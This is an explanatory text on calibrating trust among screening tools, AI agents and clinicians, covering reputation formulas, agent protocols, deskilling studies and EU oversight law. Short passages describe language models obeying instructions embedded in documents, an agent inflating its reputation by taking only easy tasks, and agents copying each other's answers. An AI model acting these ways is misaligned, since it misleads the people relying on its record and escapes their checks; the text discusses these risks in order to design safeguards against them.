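A clinic may run several programs, and one often acts on another's output before a person sees it. In the earlier example, one program discards blurred images, a second flags the rest and a third drafts the report. Suppose the third receives a message that a scan looks suspicious and the woman should come back. It needs to check who sent the message, whether the sender is allowed to ask for a recall, and whether the sender detects tumours reliably.

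A digital signature resolves only the first question. The flagging program signs its message with a secret key, and the receiving program checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the message came from someone who holds the secret key. But the clinic's billing program could also validly sign a recall request, even though nobody has authorized it to recall patients. The receiver therefore also needs a list of what each sender may request. Even a signed and authorized flag may be wrong, as 99 of the example tool's 107 flags are.

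An informational draft published through the IETF, the body that develops Internet standards, divides the problem of trust for AI agents into five layers: identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust. Attestation usually means proof of which software is running. According to the draft, current systems tend to conflate these layers.

### Turning a record into a score

To judge whether a sender is good at a task, a program can use the sender's past results. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to do this for online trade, where buyers and sellers are strangers:

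score = (good outcomes + 1) ÷ (good outcomes + bad outcomes + 2)

The example tool flagged eight of ten cancers, so its score for detecting cancer is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. A tool with one good outcome and no bad ones scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and an untried tool scores 0.5. The 1 added to the good outcomes and the 2 added to the total come from assuming at the start that every success rate is equally likely. They prevent one lucky result from producing a perfect score, and they matter less as cases accumulate.

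Someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If the clinic scored a tool by the share of its answers that were right, even a tool that never flagged anyone would score 0.99.

Records from different sources can be added together. If a second clinic has seen the same tool catch five cancers and miss one, the joint record is 13 good and three bad outcomes, which gives 0.78. This works only if the two clinics didn't count the same patients. Jøsang and Ismail also allow an outcome to be partly good and partly bad, and let expensive transactions count for more, so that an agent can't build a reputation on trivial ones.

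The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Two good outcomes and no bad ones give 0.75, the same as eight good and two bad. Under the same starting assumption, the chance that the tool fails more often than it succeeds is 12.5 per cent with the shorter record and about 3 per cent with the longer one. A program that requires 95 per cent confidence that a tool succeeds more often than it fails would accept the tool with the longer record and reject the other. Similarly, a tool that failed in ten of 20 cases scores 0.5, the same as a tool that nobody has tried.

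A program should therefore store the counts as well as the score. How many cases it needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes a scheme by Manchala in which the more expensive a transaction is, the better a party's history must be before others will deal with it without checks.

### Passing trust along a chain

A clinic that has never used a particular screening tool can ask a neighbouring hospital's program about it. The clinic then needs two kinds of trust, which Jøsang distinguishes. *Functional trust* is trust in a party to do the task, here finding tumours. *Referral trust* is trust in a party to recommend someone who can. A hospital may judge screening tools well without having a good one, so the two kinds of trust need separate records.

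Suppose the neighbour has made ten earlier recommendations, eight of them good. It now reports that the tool caught 18 cancers and missed two, a record that would score 0.86 if the clinic had collected it itself. Jøsang and Ismail's rule for discounting second-hand evidence is

good outcomes passed on = 2 × R × g ÷ [(S + 2) × (g + b + 2) + 2 × R]

R and S are the neighbour's good and bad recommendations (8 and 2), and g and b are the tool's reported good and bad outcomes (18 and 2). The result is 288 ÷ 104, or about 2.8 good outcomes passed on. Replacing g with b in the numerator gives about 0.3 bad outcomes passed on. The 20 reported cases count only as much as three of the clinic's own, and the tool's score is 0.74. If the report had passed through a second hospital with the same record for recommendations, the score would be 0.66.

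A simpler method multiplies the scores along the chain, but this counts doubt about a neighbour as evidence against the tool. With one neighbour, the tool's score is 0.75 × 0.86, or 0.65. With two it is 0.49, which ranks a tool with a good record below an untried one at 0.5. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, a long chain gives a score close to 0.5 with almost no evidence behind it, which better reflects how little is known.

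Some researchers leave open which rule to use for combining trust along a chain. *A Simple Logical Approach to Reasoning with and about Trust* (Parsons, Sklar and McBurney, 2011) gives an example in which John trusts Mary to degree 0.9 and Mary trusts Jane to degree 0.7. John's trust in Jane would be 0.63 if a system multiplied the two values, or 0.7 if it took the lower one. The paper's logic also records the facts and rules behind each conclusion. A program can then prefer a conclusion based on a direct chain to one based on a looser rule, such as that two people who both trust Jane should also trust each other's other contacts. Singh's conditional links, described earlier, can also be chained, but they have no degrees of trust to reduce along the chain.

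Trust can be passed on only within its *scope*, the task it applies to. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either job. A chain of trust is valid only if the task at its end falls within the scope of every earlier link. A clinic that trusts its neighbour's judgement of mammography tools in general can accept its recommendation of a tool for dense breasts, but if it trusts the neighbour only on dense breasts, it can't accept a recommendation of a tool for all patients.

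If two hospitals both recommend a tool because a third told them about it, the clinic has one piece of evidence that looks like two. Jøsang proposes that each party base its own recommendations only on first-hand experience and pass on other people's unaltered, so that the receiver can see where they came from.

### How a good reputation can mislead

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. The way scores are calculated makes this kind of fraud easy. A tool that caught two cancers and missed eight scores 0.25, but 30 invented good ratings would raise its score to 0.79.

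A badly rated agent can also start again under a new name. The tool that scored 0.25 would get 0.5 as a newcomer. A system could give newcomers a lower score to discourage this, but honest newcomers would then find it harder to get the first few jobs they need to prove themselves.

A reputation based on accurate records can still be out of date. Suppose a tool caught 90 of 100 cancers, then only three of the next ten after a software update. Its score is still 0.84. Jøsang and Ismail's solution is a *forgetting factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old counts each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.9, and with hits and misses evenly mixed in each period, the score falls to about 0.51. But with this factor the whole record never counts for more than ten cases, so a short run of bad luck can also lower the score sharply.

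An agent's skill at one task may be a poor guide to its skill at another, and an agent that chooses its own work can exploit this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It also distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the private threshold a client sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task. Signed credentials for a specific capability would help if the signer has tested that capability.

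### Paying and checking as well as trusting

A program with no record of anyone may refuse to delegate and so never build one up. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem among agents that join and leave too quickly to learn about each other. They propose making the first dealings safer through payment by results, monitoring, and the effect of each result on the supplier's future income.

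Suppose a supplier can work carefully at a cost of 2 or carelessly at a cost of 1, and would succeed 90 per cent of the time with care and 60 per cent without. For a flat fee, it does better to be careless. If the client instead pays a fee *w* only for a good result, care is the better choice for the supplier when

0.9 × w − 2 > 0.6 × w − 1

which means that w must be more than about 3.3. The client then pays about 3 on average, which leaves the supplier about 1 after its costs. If the supplier could earn more than that by refusing the job, the client would have to offer more.

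The client could instead monitor the supplier and pay it 3 for careful work, but if monitoring costs 2, the total is 5. Payment by results is cheaper, but the client has to know the 90 and 60 per cent figures to set the fee, and it learns them by monitoring.

Burnett and colleagues' simulation had 40 clients and 500 suppliers over 500 rounds. Clients that relied on general trust scores gained 1.8 points per round on average. Clients that paid by results but never monitored gained roughly zero, because they never learned how effort affected success. Adding monitoring raised the gain to about 2.4. Counting the effect on a supplier's reputation as part of its pay raised the gain to about 3.6. Clients monitored heavily at first and less as they learned, but never stopped completely, because new suppliers kept arriving.

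The simulated suppliers responded to payment exactly as the theory assumes and reported their costs truthfully. A bonus won't make a screening tool examine a scan more carefully, but it might lead the vendor to improve the tool, so a hospital could write such a contract with the vendor. The hospital would have to word it carefully, since a vendor paid only for detected cancers could earn the most by having the tool flag everyone.

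### How agent protocols handle trust

These questions have become more pressing as companies connect agents built on language models, which can plan a task, use other software and hire other agents. Two widely used protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages, are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, through which agents find each other and hand over tasks. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, point out that both protocols define how parties communicate but leave each application to decide whom to trust. In Agent2Agent, an agent advertises its skills on an "AgentCard". If the card lists tumour detection, that is the owner's claim about what the agent can do.

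*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares such protocols by how they support trust. The table applies the paper's six categories to a screening tool.

| Category | What it could mean for a screening tool |
|---|---|
| Brief | A credential from a testing laboratory that others can check |
| Claim | The vendor's own description of the tool |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that the approved version produced this answer |
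| Stake | A deposit that the vendor loses if the tool breaks its terms |
| Reputation | Ratings from hospitals that have used the tool |
| Constraint | Limits that let the tool suggest a recall but not book one |

Proof in this sense can show that the right program ran on the right scan, but a poor program can run correctly and still miss tumours. Constraint is the only one of the six that limits the harm when all the other evidence is misleading. It works best when ordinary software enforces it, because a language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text and may treat something in a document as a legitimate request. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) argues for safeguards that work independently of the model, citing research on the limits of relying on a language model alone for security.

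Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a protocol launched in January 2026, tries to help agents trust each other when their owners are strangers. It keeps three registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. The registries are for agents' identities, clients' ratings, and independent checks of agents' work. Security is supposed to increase with the stakes. Client ratings would be enough for ordering a pizza, but for a medical diagnosis, another party might rerun the work and lose a deposit if it cheated.

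Xiong and colleagues examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removal of the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

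Most of the registered identities therefore belonged to no working agent. Registration was also concentrated, and on Ethereum 1 per cent of owners held 58.5 per cent of the agents. The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by creating other accounts. Making or ruining a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The share of fake reviewers is an estimate because it depends on how the researchers identified coordination, but even a much lower share would make the ratings hard to use.

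Honest ratings would also have been a problem, because reviewers could score anything they liked. A 99 might refer to the share of time an agent was online or the share of its tasks that succeeded. One extreme value could shift an agent's total, and few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Even if proof of payment were required, an owner could pay its own agent from another account and lose little more than the transaction fee.

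The identities are also less stable than a person's name. An owner can sell one or change the description and services attached to it. Since the ratings belong to the identity, a buyer could inherit a good record and run different software under the same identity.

The registry of independent checks, intended for high-stakes work, had not yet opened on any of the three blockchains. *ERC-8004* was only a few months old, so these results describe a first attempt. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey from August, describes the whole field as at an early stage, with most work still on local protocols, proposed designs and single prototypes.

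### Agents that agree too easily

Suppose a hospital asks three programs for a yes-or-no answer about each doubtful scan and goes with the majority. Each program alone is right 80 per cent of the time. In the middle row of the table, the second and third programs see the first one's answer, copy it half the time, and otherwise answer independently.

| How the programs answer | All three agree | Right when all three agree | Majority is right |
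|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| Two copy the first half of the time | 72% | 90% | 82% |
| All make the same errors | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Copying makes the programs agree more often, so they look more reliable, but it removes most of the benefit of using three. The share of all scans on which all three agree on a wrong answer rises from 0.8 to 7.2 per cent.

How often real agents give up a right answer for another agent's wrong one probably depends on the model, the task and how the message is worded. Language models tend to give way to their users, as described earlier, and they may well give way to other agents too, since they receive both kinds of opinion as text. But a model may treat a message differently when it is identified as coming from another program, so rates measured with users are only a rough guide.

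Agents can also make the same mistakes without communicating. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods, so the models may pick up the same misconceptions and miss the same rare cases. This may explain why Shi and colleagues found overlapping errors in Sonnet and Gemini, which are made by competing companies. The errors of two agents that run the same model under different names would probably overlap even more.

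A reputation score can't reveal this overlap, because it rates each agent separately. Ten agents with verified identities and good records may amount to little more than one opinion if they all run on one model. A program that counts their votes should record which model each one uses and collect every answer before showing any agent the others'. It can also test for overlap by giving the agents cases with known answers and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones. If their errors usually coincide, adding a less accurate judge that makes different mistakes may help more than adding another agent of the same kind.

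### When the machine judges the person

A machine may also need to decide how far to trust a person. For example, a program that refers a difficult scan for a second reading might have to judge whether the clinician on duty can interpret it and will look at it properly. Researchers at Delft University of Technology call such a judgement *artificial trust*. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this trust, like people's trust in machines, can be too high or too low. A car trusts a person too much if it hands control to someone who can't drive, and too little if it refuses a capable driver.

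The program can't observe skill or motivation directly. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call such inner qualities *krypta* and the visible signs of them *manifesta*. A clinician's past results are a sign of her ability. For trust between people, researchers often add benevolence, which is wishing the other party well, and integrity, which is holding to acceptable principles. Which qualities matter depends on the work. A rescue team may have to choose whom to save first, so integrity matters there, but on an assembly line ability may be enough. A newly formed team has no history, so the program must base its first estimate on superficial signs and correct it with later experience.

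Centeio Jorge's dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), focuses on competence and willingness, the two beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone put at the centre of trust. She finds that people often choose tasks by weighing drawbacks, such as effort and time, against benefits, such as a reward. For example, a clinician who is good at reading difficult scans may still not want to read 60 more at the end of a shift.

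Willingness is hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who takes two minutes over a scan instead of one may be tired, unusually careful or on the telephone. The 2024 chapter lists several mathematical methods for inferring inner qualities from visible signs, and reports that nobody had yet used them successfully to estimate trustworthiness while interacting with people. Estimates are also hard to check. One proposition Centeio Jorge defended with her dissertation is that models of human behaviour have no ground truth.

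A raw accuracy rate can be unfair, even though competence looks easier to measure. Suppose the clinician is right on 80 per cent of hard scans and 95 per cent of easy ones, while a colleague is right on 75 and 90 per cent. If the clinician gets 80 hard scans and 20 easy ones, and the colleague gets the reverse, the clinician is right on 83 per cent overall and the colleague on 87 per cent, although the clinician is better at both kinds of scan.

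| | Hard scans right | Easy scans right | Total right | Score by the beta formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 64 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 83 of 100 | 0.82 |
| Colleague | 15 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 87 of 100 | 0.86 |

A program that used these scores would trust the less skilled person more, because the clinic had given the more skilled one harder scans. Separate scores for hard and easy scans would correct this if each group contained enough cases. They wouldn't help with outcomes the clinic never learns, such as cancers among women neither person recalled. And if the program responded to a low score on hard scans by sending her fewer of them, she would have little chance to raise it.

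Estimating willingness also means watching people at work. Researchers have measured trust by recording brain and heart activity, which the Delft chapter describes as unrealistic for everyday teamwork. Logs of clicks and reading times are much easier to collect, and staff may not know that anyone keeps them. A hospital that collects these logs to help a program choose a second reader could later use them to discipline slow readers. Clinicians who know about the logs may linger over easy scans to look conscientious, and reading time would then no longer be a useful sign.

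Centeio Jorge warns that giving machines the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy. The possible risks she lists include social exclusion and mutual distrust between people and machines. A clinician who finds that a program has been passing her over without telling her has some reason to distrust it in return. The clinician should at least be able to see her score and the cases it is based on, and to have a person correct it if, for example, most of those cases were hard.

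Centeio Jorge suggests asking people directly about their competence and willingness, which requires less observation and gives them some say in the result. Their answers can also be wrong, since a clinician may overestimate her skill, or hide that she is tired if she thinks admitting it will count against her. In one of Centeio Jorge's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences, but only when the work wasn't critical. When it was urgent or the stakes were high, they cared most about efficiency.

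## Keeping trust calibrated once a system is in use

If a hospital knows how well the clinician and the screening tool each read different kinds of scan, it can have a program assign each new scan to one or the other. But a division of work that works well at launch may work badly two years later, because the tool, the patients and the clinician all change.

### Dividing the cases

*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes four rules for dividing work between people and machines. A task can go to whichever the law requires, whichever does it better, or whichever gives the best result for the cost. It can also go to a person because the people affected want one involved.

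A simple way to apply the second rule is a confidence threshold. The tool decides alone when it is at least 70 per cent sure, for example, and passes on the rest. But this ignores how well the clinician reads the scans she receives. *Learning to defer*, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes both parties into account. In its simplest form, the program passes a case on when

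person's chance of being right − cost of her time > machine's chance of being right

The cost is in the same units as the chances. Suppose it is zero, and 100 doubtful scans are of three kinds.

| | Ordinary (60 scans) | Scarred (25) | Faint (15) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reads everything | 92% right | 60% right | 65% right | 80 |
| Clinician reads everything | 80% right | 80% right | 55% right | 76 |
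| 70 per cent threshold | Tool | Clinician | Clinician | 83 |
| Learning to defer | Tool | Clinician | Tool | 85 |

The threshold passes on the faint scans because the tool is unsure about them, although the clinician is even worse at reading them.

To learn this division, the program needs the clinician's verdicts on all three kinds of scan. Once the program is in use, she no longer reads the ordinary and faint scans, so its record of her skill on them goes out of date.

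She also gets less practice, since she now reads only 25 of every 100 scans, all of them hard. *Ontological deskilling* describes the concern that clinicians who delegate tasks lose chances for repetition and correction. If her accuracy on scarred scans fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the joint total would drop to 80, which the tool can reach alone. A program that kept using her old record would keep sending her those scans. If it updated the record, it might handle them itself, and she would get no practice at all.

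The hospital can interrupt this process by sending her some easy scans at random. If the tool cleared the 893 unflagged scans in the screening example by itself, she could read one in 20 of them. That would take about 22 minutes at the German radiologists' pace of 30 seconds a scan. She would stay familiar with healthy breasts but would see a missed cancer only about once in ten such batches. She would also need old scans with known cancers to practise finding tumours.

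### When the tool or its surroundings change

An update can make a tool more accurate but make the joint decisions worse. In an earlier example, the clinician followed the tool on ordinary scans, where it was right 92 per cent of the time. She used her own judgement on the unusual quarter, where she was right 80 per cent of the time and the tool 60 per cent. If a new version is right on 88 per cent of both kinds and she doesn't change when she follows it, the tool's overall accuracy rises from 84 to 88 per cent, but the accuracy of the joint decisions falls from 89 to 86 per cent.

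| | Tool alone | Clinician follows it on ordinary scans only | Clinician always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| New version | 88% | 86% | 88% |

The tool's accuracy has improved by four points, but the accuracy of a clinician who keeps to her old habit falls by three. Even if she adapted immediately, her accuracy would be one point lower than before, because the tool now makes its mistakes in cases where she can't avoid them. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, proposes measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, and training new versions to avoid introducing new errors.

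A tool's performance can also change without an update. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, thinks developers train algorithms for a particular moment and that the algorithms' behaviour shifts as the world changes. A new X-ray machine or a different group of patients could change how well a tool performs, and the clinician's trust would then be based on how it used to perform.

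Trust can drift even if the tool and its surroundings stay the same. A long run without failure lowers vigilance, as described earlier. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns of "operator's dropout", in which people who don't have to stay actively engaged come to rely on a system too much. False alarms reduce trust. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, about software that marks possible growths on their screen. Some had switched it off because of false alarms, and most of the late-career endoscopists had stopped using it. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, which limits the hot stove effect.

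### Cues that respond to behaviour

A system can check for signs that someone relies on it too much or too little and intervene only when it finds them. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested this in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). In a simulation, 116 people looked for potholes with a drone whose automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather. They could use the automatic inspection or inspect the road themselves. If someone kept choosing the automatic inspection when manual inspection would have been better, the system showed a simple cue suggesting that they think again. These cues helped people correct their over-reliance.

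The method needs an estimate of who is more likely to be right, and it can warn people who are not relying on the system. Suppose the clinician is right on 80 per cent of scarred scans and the screening tool on 60 per cent, and the tool warns her whenever their answers match on at least five of the last six such scans. If their errors are independent, a clinician who ignored the tool would still trigger the warning about 18 per cent of the time, because the two often agree anyway. Counting only the cases in which she changed her first answer would avoid this, but she would have to answer before seeing the tool's advice. If the warnings were often mistaken, she would also learn to ignore them.

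### Repairing trust after an error

In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had a robot guide people badly through a simulated building, then offer to guide them again in an emergency. An apology or a promise to do better had little effect right after the mistake, but worked better when people were about to decide whether to follow the robot again. Apologizing or promising didn't make the robot a better guide, so this technique could restore trust that people had been right to lose.

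A hospital should therefore aim for accurate trust, which may be lower than before. If a tool has caught 80 of 100 cancers and then misses another, the beta formula from the previous section lowers its score only from 0.794 to 0.786. A clinician who stops using the tool after that one miss has overreacted. But if it has missed four tumours in a row since a new X-ray machine arrived, she has good reason to suspect a fault. After a serious miss, the hospital could show her the tool's full record, the kinds of scan affected and what the vendor has changed. It could then run the tool in the background for a few weeks so she can check the repair before relying on the tool. Researchers have studied apologies much more than this kind of evidence.

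### Detection without assistance after routine use

The best-known study of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

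| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that using the software may make doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

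The study was observational, so other changes may explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Examinations at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which may partly reflect *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

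In randomized trials, such software raised detection by about eight points on average. In this study, detection with the software was three points lower than unassisted detection had been before the software was introduced, although that difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection with or without the software. So would a loss of skill, if doctors had also begun to search less carefully when the software was on. The figures don't show which of these was the cause. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using software does weaken unassisted performance, randomized trials may exaggerate its benefit, because the same doctors treat the comparison group.

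In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as *skill reallocation*. Endoscopists may spend less time scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. That would be harmless as long as they kept the skills they need when the software fails. This explanation fits the study's result that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. But such growths were rare, and nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In a reply published alongside the letter, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

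### Newer evidence on lost skill

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

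| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved with the software. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the group's rate after the software was removed was no longer clearly different from its rate in the first phase. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced group's results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect almost as large as the Polish one.

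*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues with over 4,700 matched cases. Doctors' detection of adenomas without the software did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by critics, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without the software. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so the groups may also have differed in ways that matching missed. Either way, a stable adenoma detection rate isn't enough to show that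 doctors have kept the skills that matter most.

Software can raise detection while it is in use, whatever happens to doctors' unassisted skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which software raised adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that such software reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

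Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so they probably lost persistence more than skill. The same could be true of the Polish endoscopists, who had decades of experience and are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. If so, keeping doctors attentive might help them more than extra training.

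Beginners risk *never-skilling*, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines as the failure to develop an ability because AI did the work. The paper distinguishes this from *deskilling*, the loss of an ability someone already has. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. In the same article, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says there is no established remedy for deskilling.

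### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category covers many uses in areas such as health, employment and credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

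These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which normally include medical devices such as the screening tool.

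The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data-protection authority's laboratory, explains that a bank employee formally made each decision but in practice followed the score.

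By the same reasoning, a clinician who recalled every flagged woman and nobody else would add little beyond signing off the tool's decisions. It is less clear whether being recalled for tests has effects "similarly significant" to those of being refused a loan. A hospital also can't prove that its oversight is real by counting overrides, because clinicians might rarely disagree with a good tool.

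Barot argues that a program that decides which cases go to a person doesn't meet the requirements of the AI Act or data-protection law unless people also intervene at several levels. This seems too strict as a general rule. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of the system, but it doesn't require a person to decide every case, and the data-protection rule has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. Vara's certification for clearing scans without a radiologist doesn't show whether such a program complies with the AI Act, because it came before the Act's high-risk duties applied.

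### Awareness and the ability to find errors

In *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Slosser, Aasa and Olsen criticized the draft of Article 14 for not specifying when a person should override a system. They argue that putting a human in the loop doesn't ensure good decisions or even make them more likely, because people wrongly override machines as well as wrongly follow them.

The stronger part of that claim doesn't hold everywhere. The German radiologists caught some cancers that the tool had tagged as normal, but this took many extra case discussions. Awareness can also help a little. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a general warning reduced the mistakes people copied from an AI, though some people who had read it still copied them.

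A clinician may know all about automation bias and still miss a faint tumour because she is tired, has 16 seconds for the scan or no longer gets enough practice. A training certificate would show only that she had learned about the bias. To find out whether she can catch the tool's mistakes, the hospital has to test her on cases that contain some. Article 14 allows such a test, because it also calls for effective oversight, but a hospital could easily rely on the certificate instead. Slosser and colleagues propose having people and machines process cases on parallel tracks, with some of each other's results hidden. This both protects and tests people's judgement, but it costs more than having one person check a machine's output.

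### A test plan for the screening tool

The plan below is for a clinic that screens 1,000 women a month, ten of whom have cancer. The tool normally flags 107 women, including eight of the ten with cancer.

| When | What the clinic measures | Result that calls for a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tool's detection of verified cancers, by breast density | Below 75% in either group | Division: clinicians read that group's scans without relying on the tool |
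| Before launch | Clinicians' accuracy on a test set, with and without the tool | No better with it | Use: the clinic doesn't introduce it |
| After each update | Old and new versions on the same verified scans | New errors where clinicians usually follow the tool | Display: clinicians answer first until they have studied examples |
| Every month | Number of flags | Below 88 or above 126 | Division: the tool clears nothing alone until the clinic finds the cause |
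| Every six months | Cancers among flagged women (normally 48) | 36 or fewer | Use: the clinic suspends the tool and tests it again |
| Every six months | Old scans with cancers the tool missed, mixed into normal work | Clinicians find clearly fewer than they do without the tool | Display: the tool's result appears only after the first reading |
| Every year | Clinicians' unaided accuracy on cancers in a test set | A fall of ten points | Division: clinicians read more scans without the tool |

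The clinic can count flags straight away, while cancers take longer to confirm and are much rarer. If the tool went from catching eight in ten cancers to five in ten, the monthly count of flagged cancers would drop from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. Over six months, the count would drop from 48 to 30. An alert set at 36 or fewer would then catch the problem nearly nine times in ten, with about one false alarm every ten years. A low count could also mean that fewer women had cancer, so the clinic should check the cancers found in other ways before concluding that the tool has got worse.

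Unaided skill is harder to measure in reading scans than in colonoscopy, where doctors find an adenoma in about a quarter of patients. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share of cancers found, the clinic needs about 290 readings of scans with cancer in each round. Ordinary screening would take over two years to produce 290 cancers, but ten clinicians could each read 29 old scans with cancer, mixed with healthy ones, in a few sessions. They should know roughly how common cancer is in the set, and the clinic should record how busy they have been. If the clinic introduced the tool to half of them a year before the others, it could also separate the tool's effect from changes that affected everyone, which the Polish study couldn't do.

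The planted scans need a safeguard so that no woman gets a letter about someone else's tumour. They are worth the trouble because clinicians' unaided skill matters more on ordinary days than when the tool breaks down. Of the 120 women with cancer who attend in a year, the tool misses 24. If clinicians became ten percentage points worse at finding those tumours, they would miss about two or three more each year. If the tool were out of service 1 per cent of the time, the same loss of skill would cause about one extra missed cancer every eight years during those outages. But if the tool clears unflagged scans alone, clinicians' skill cannot help find those 24 tumours, because nobody looks for them.
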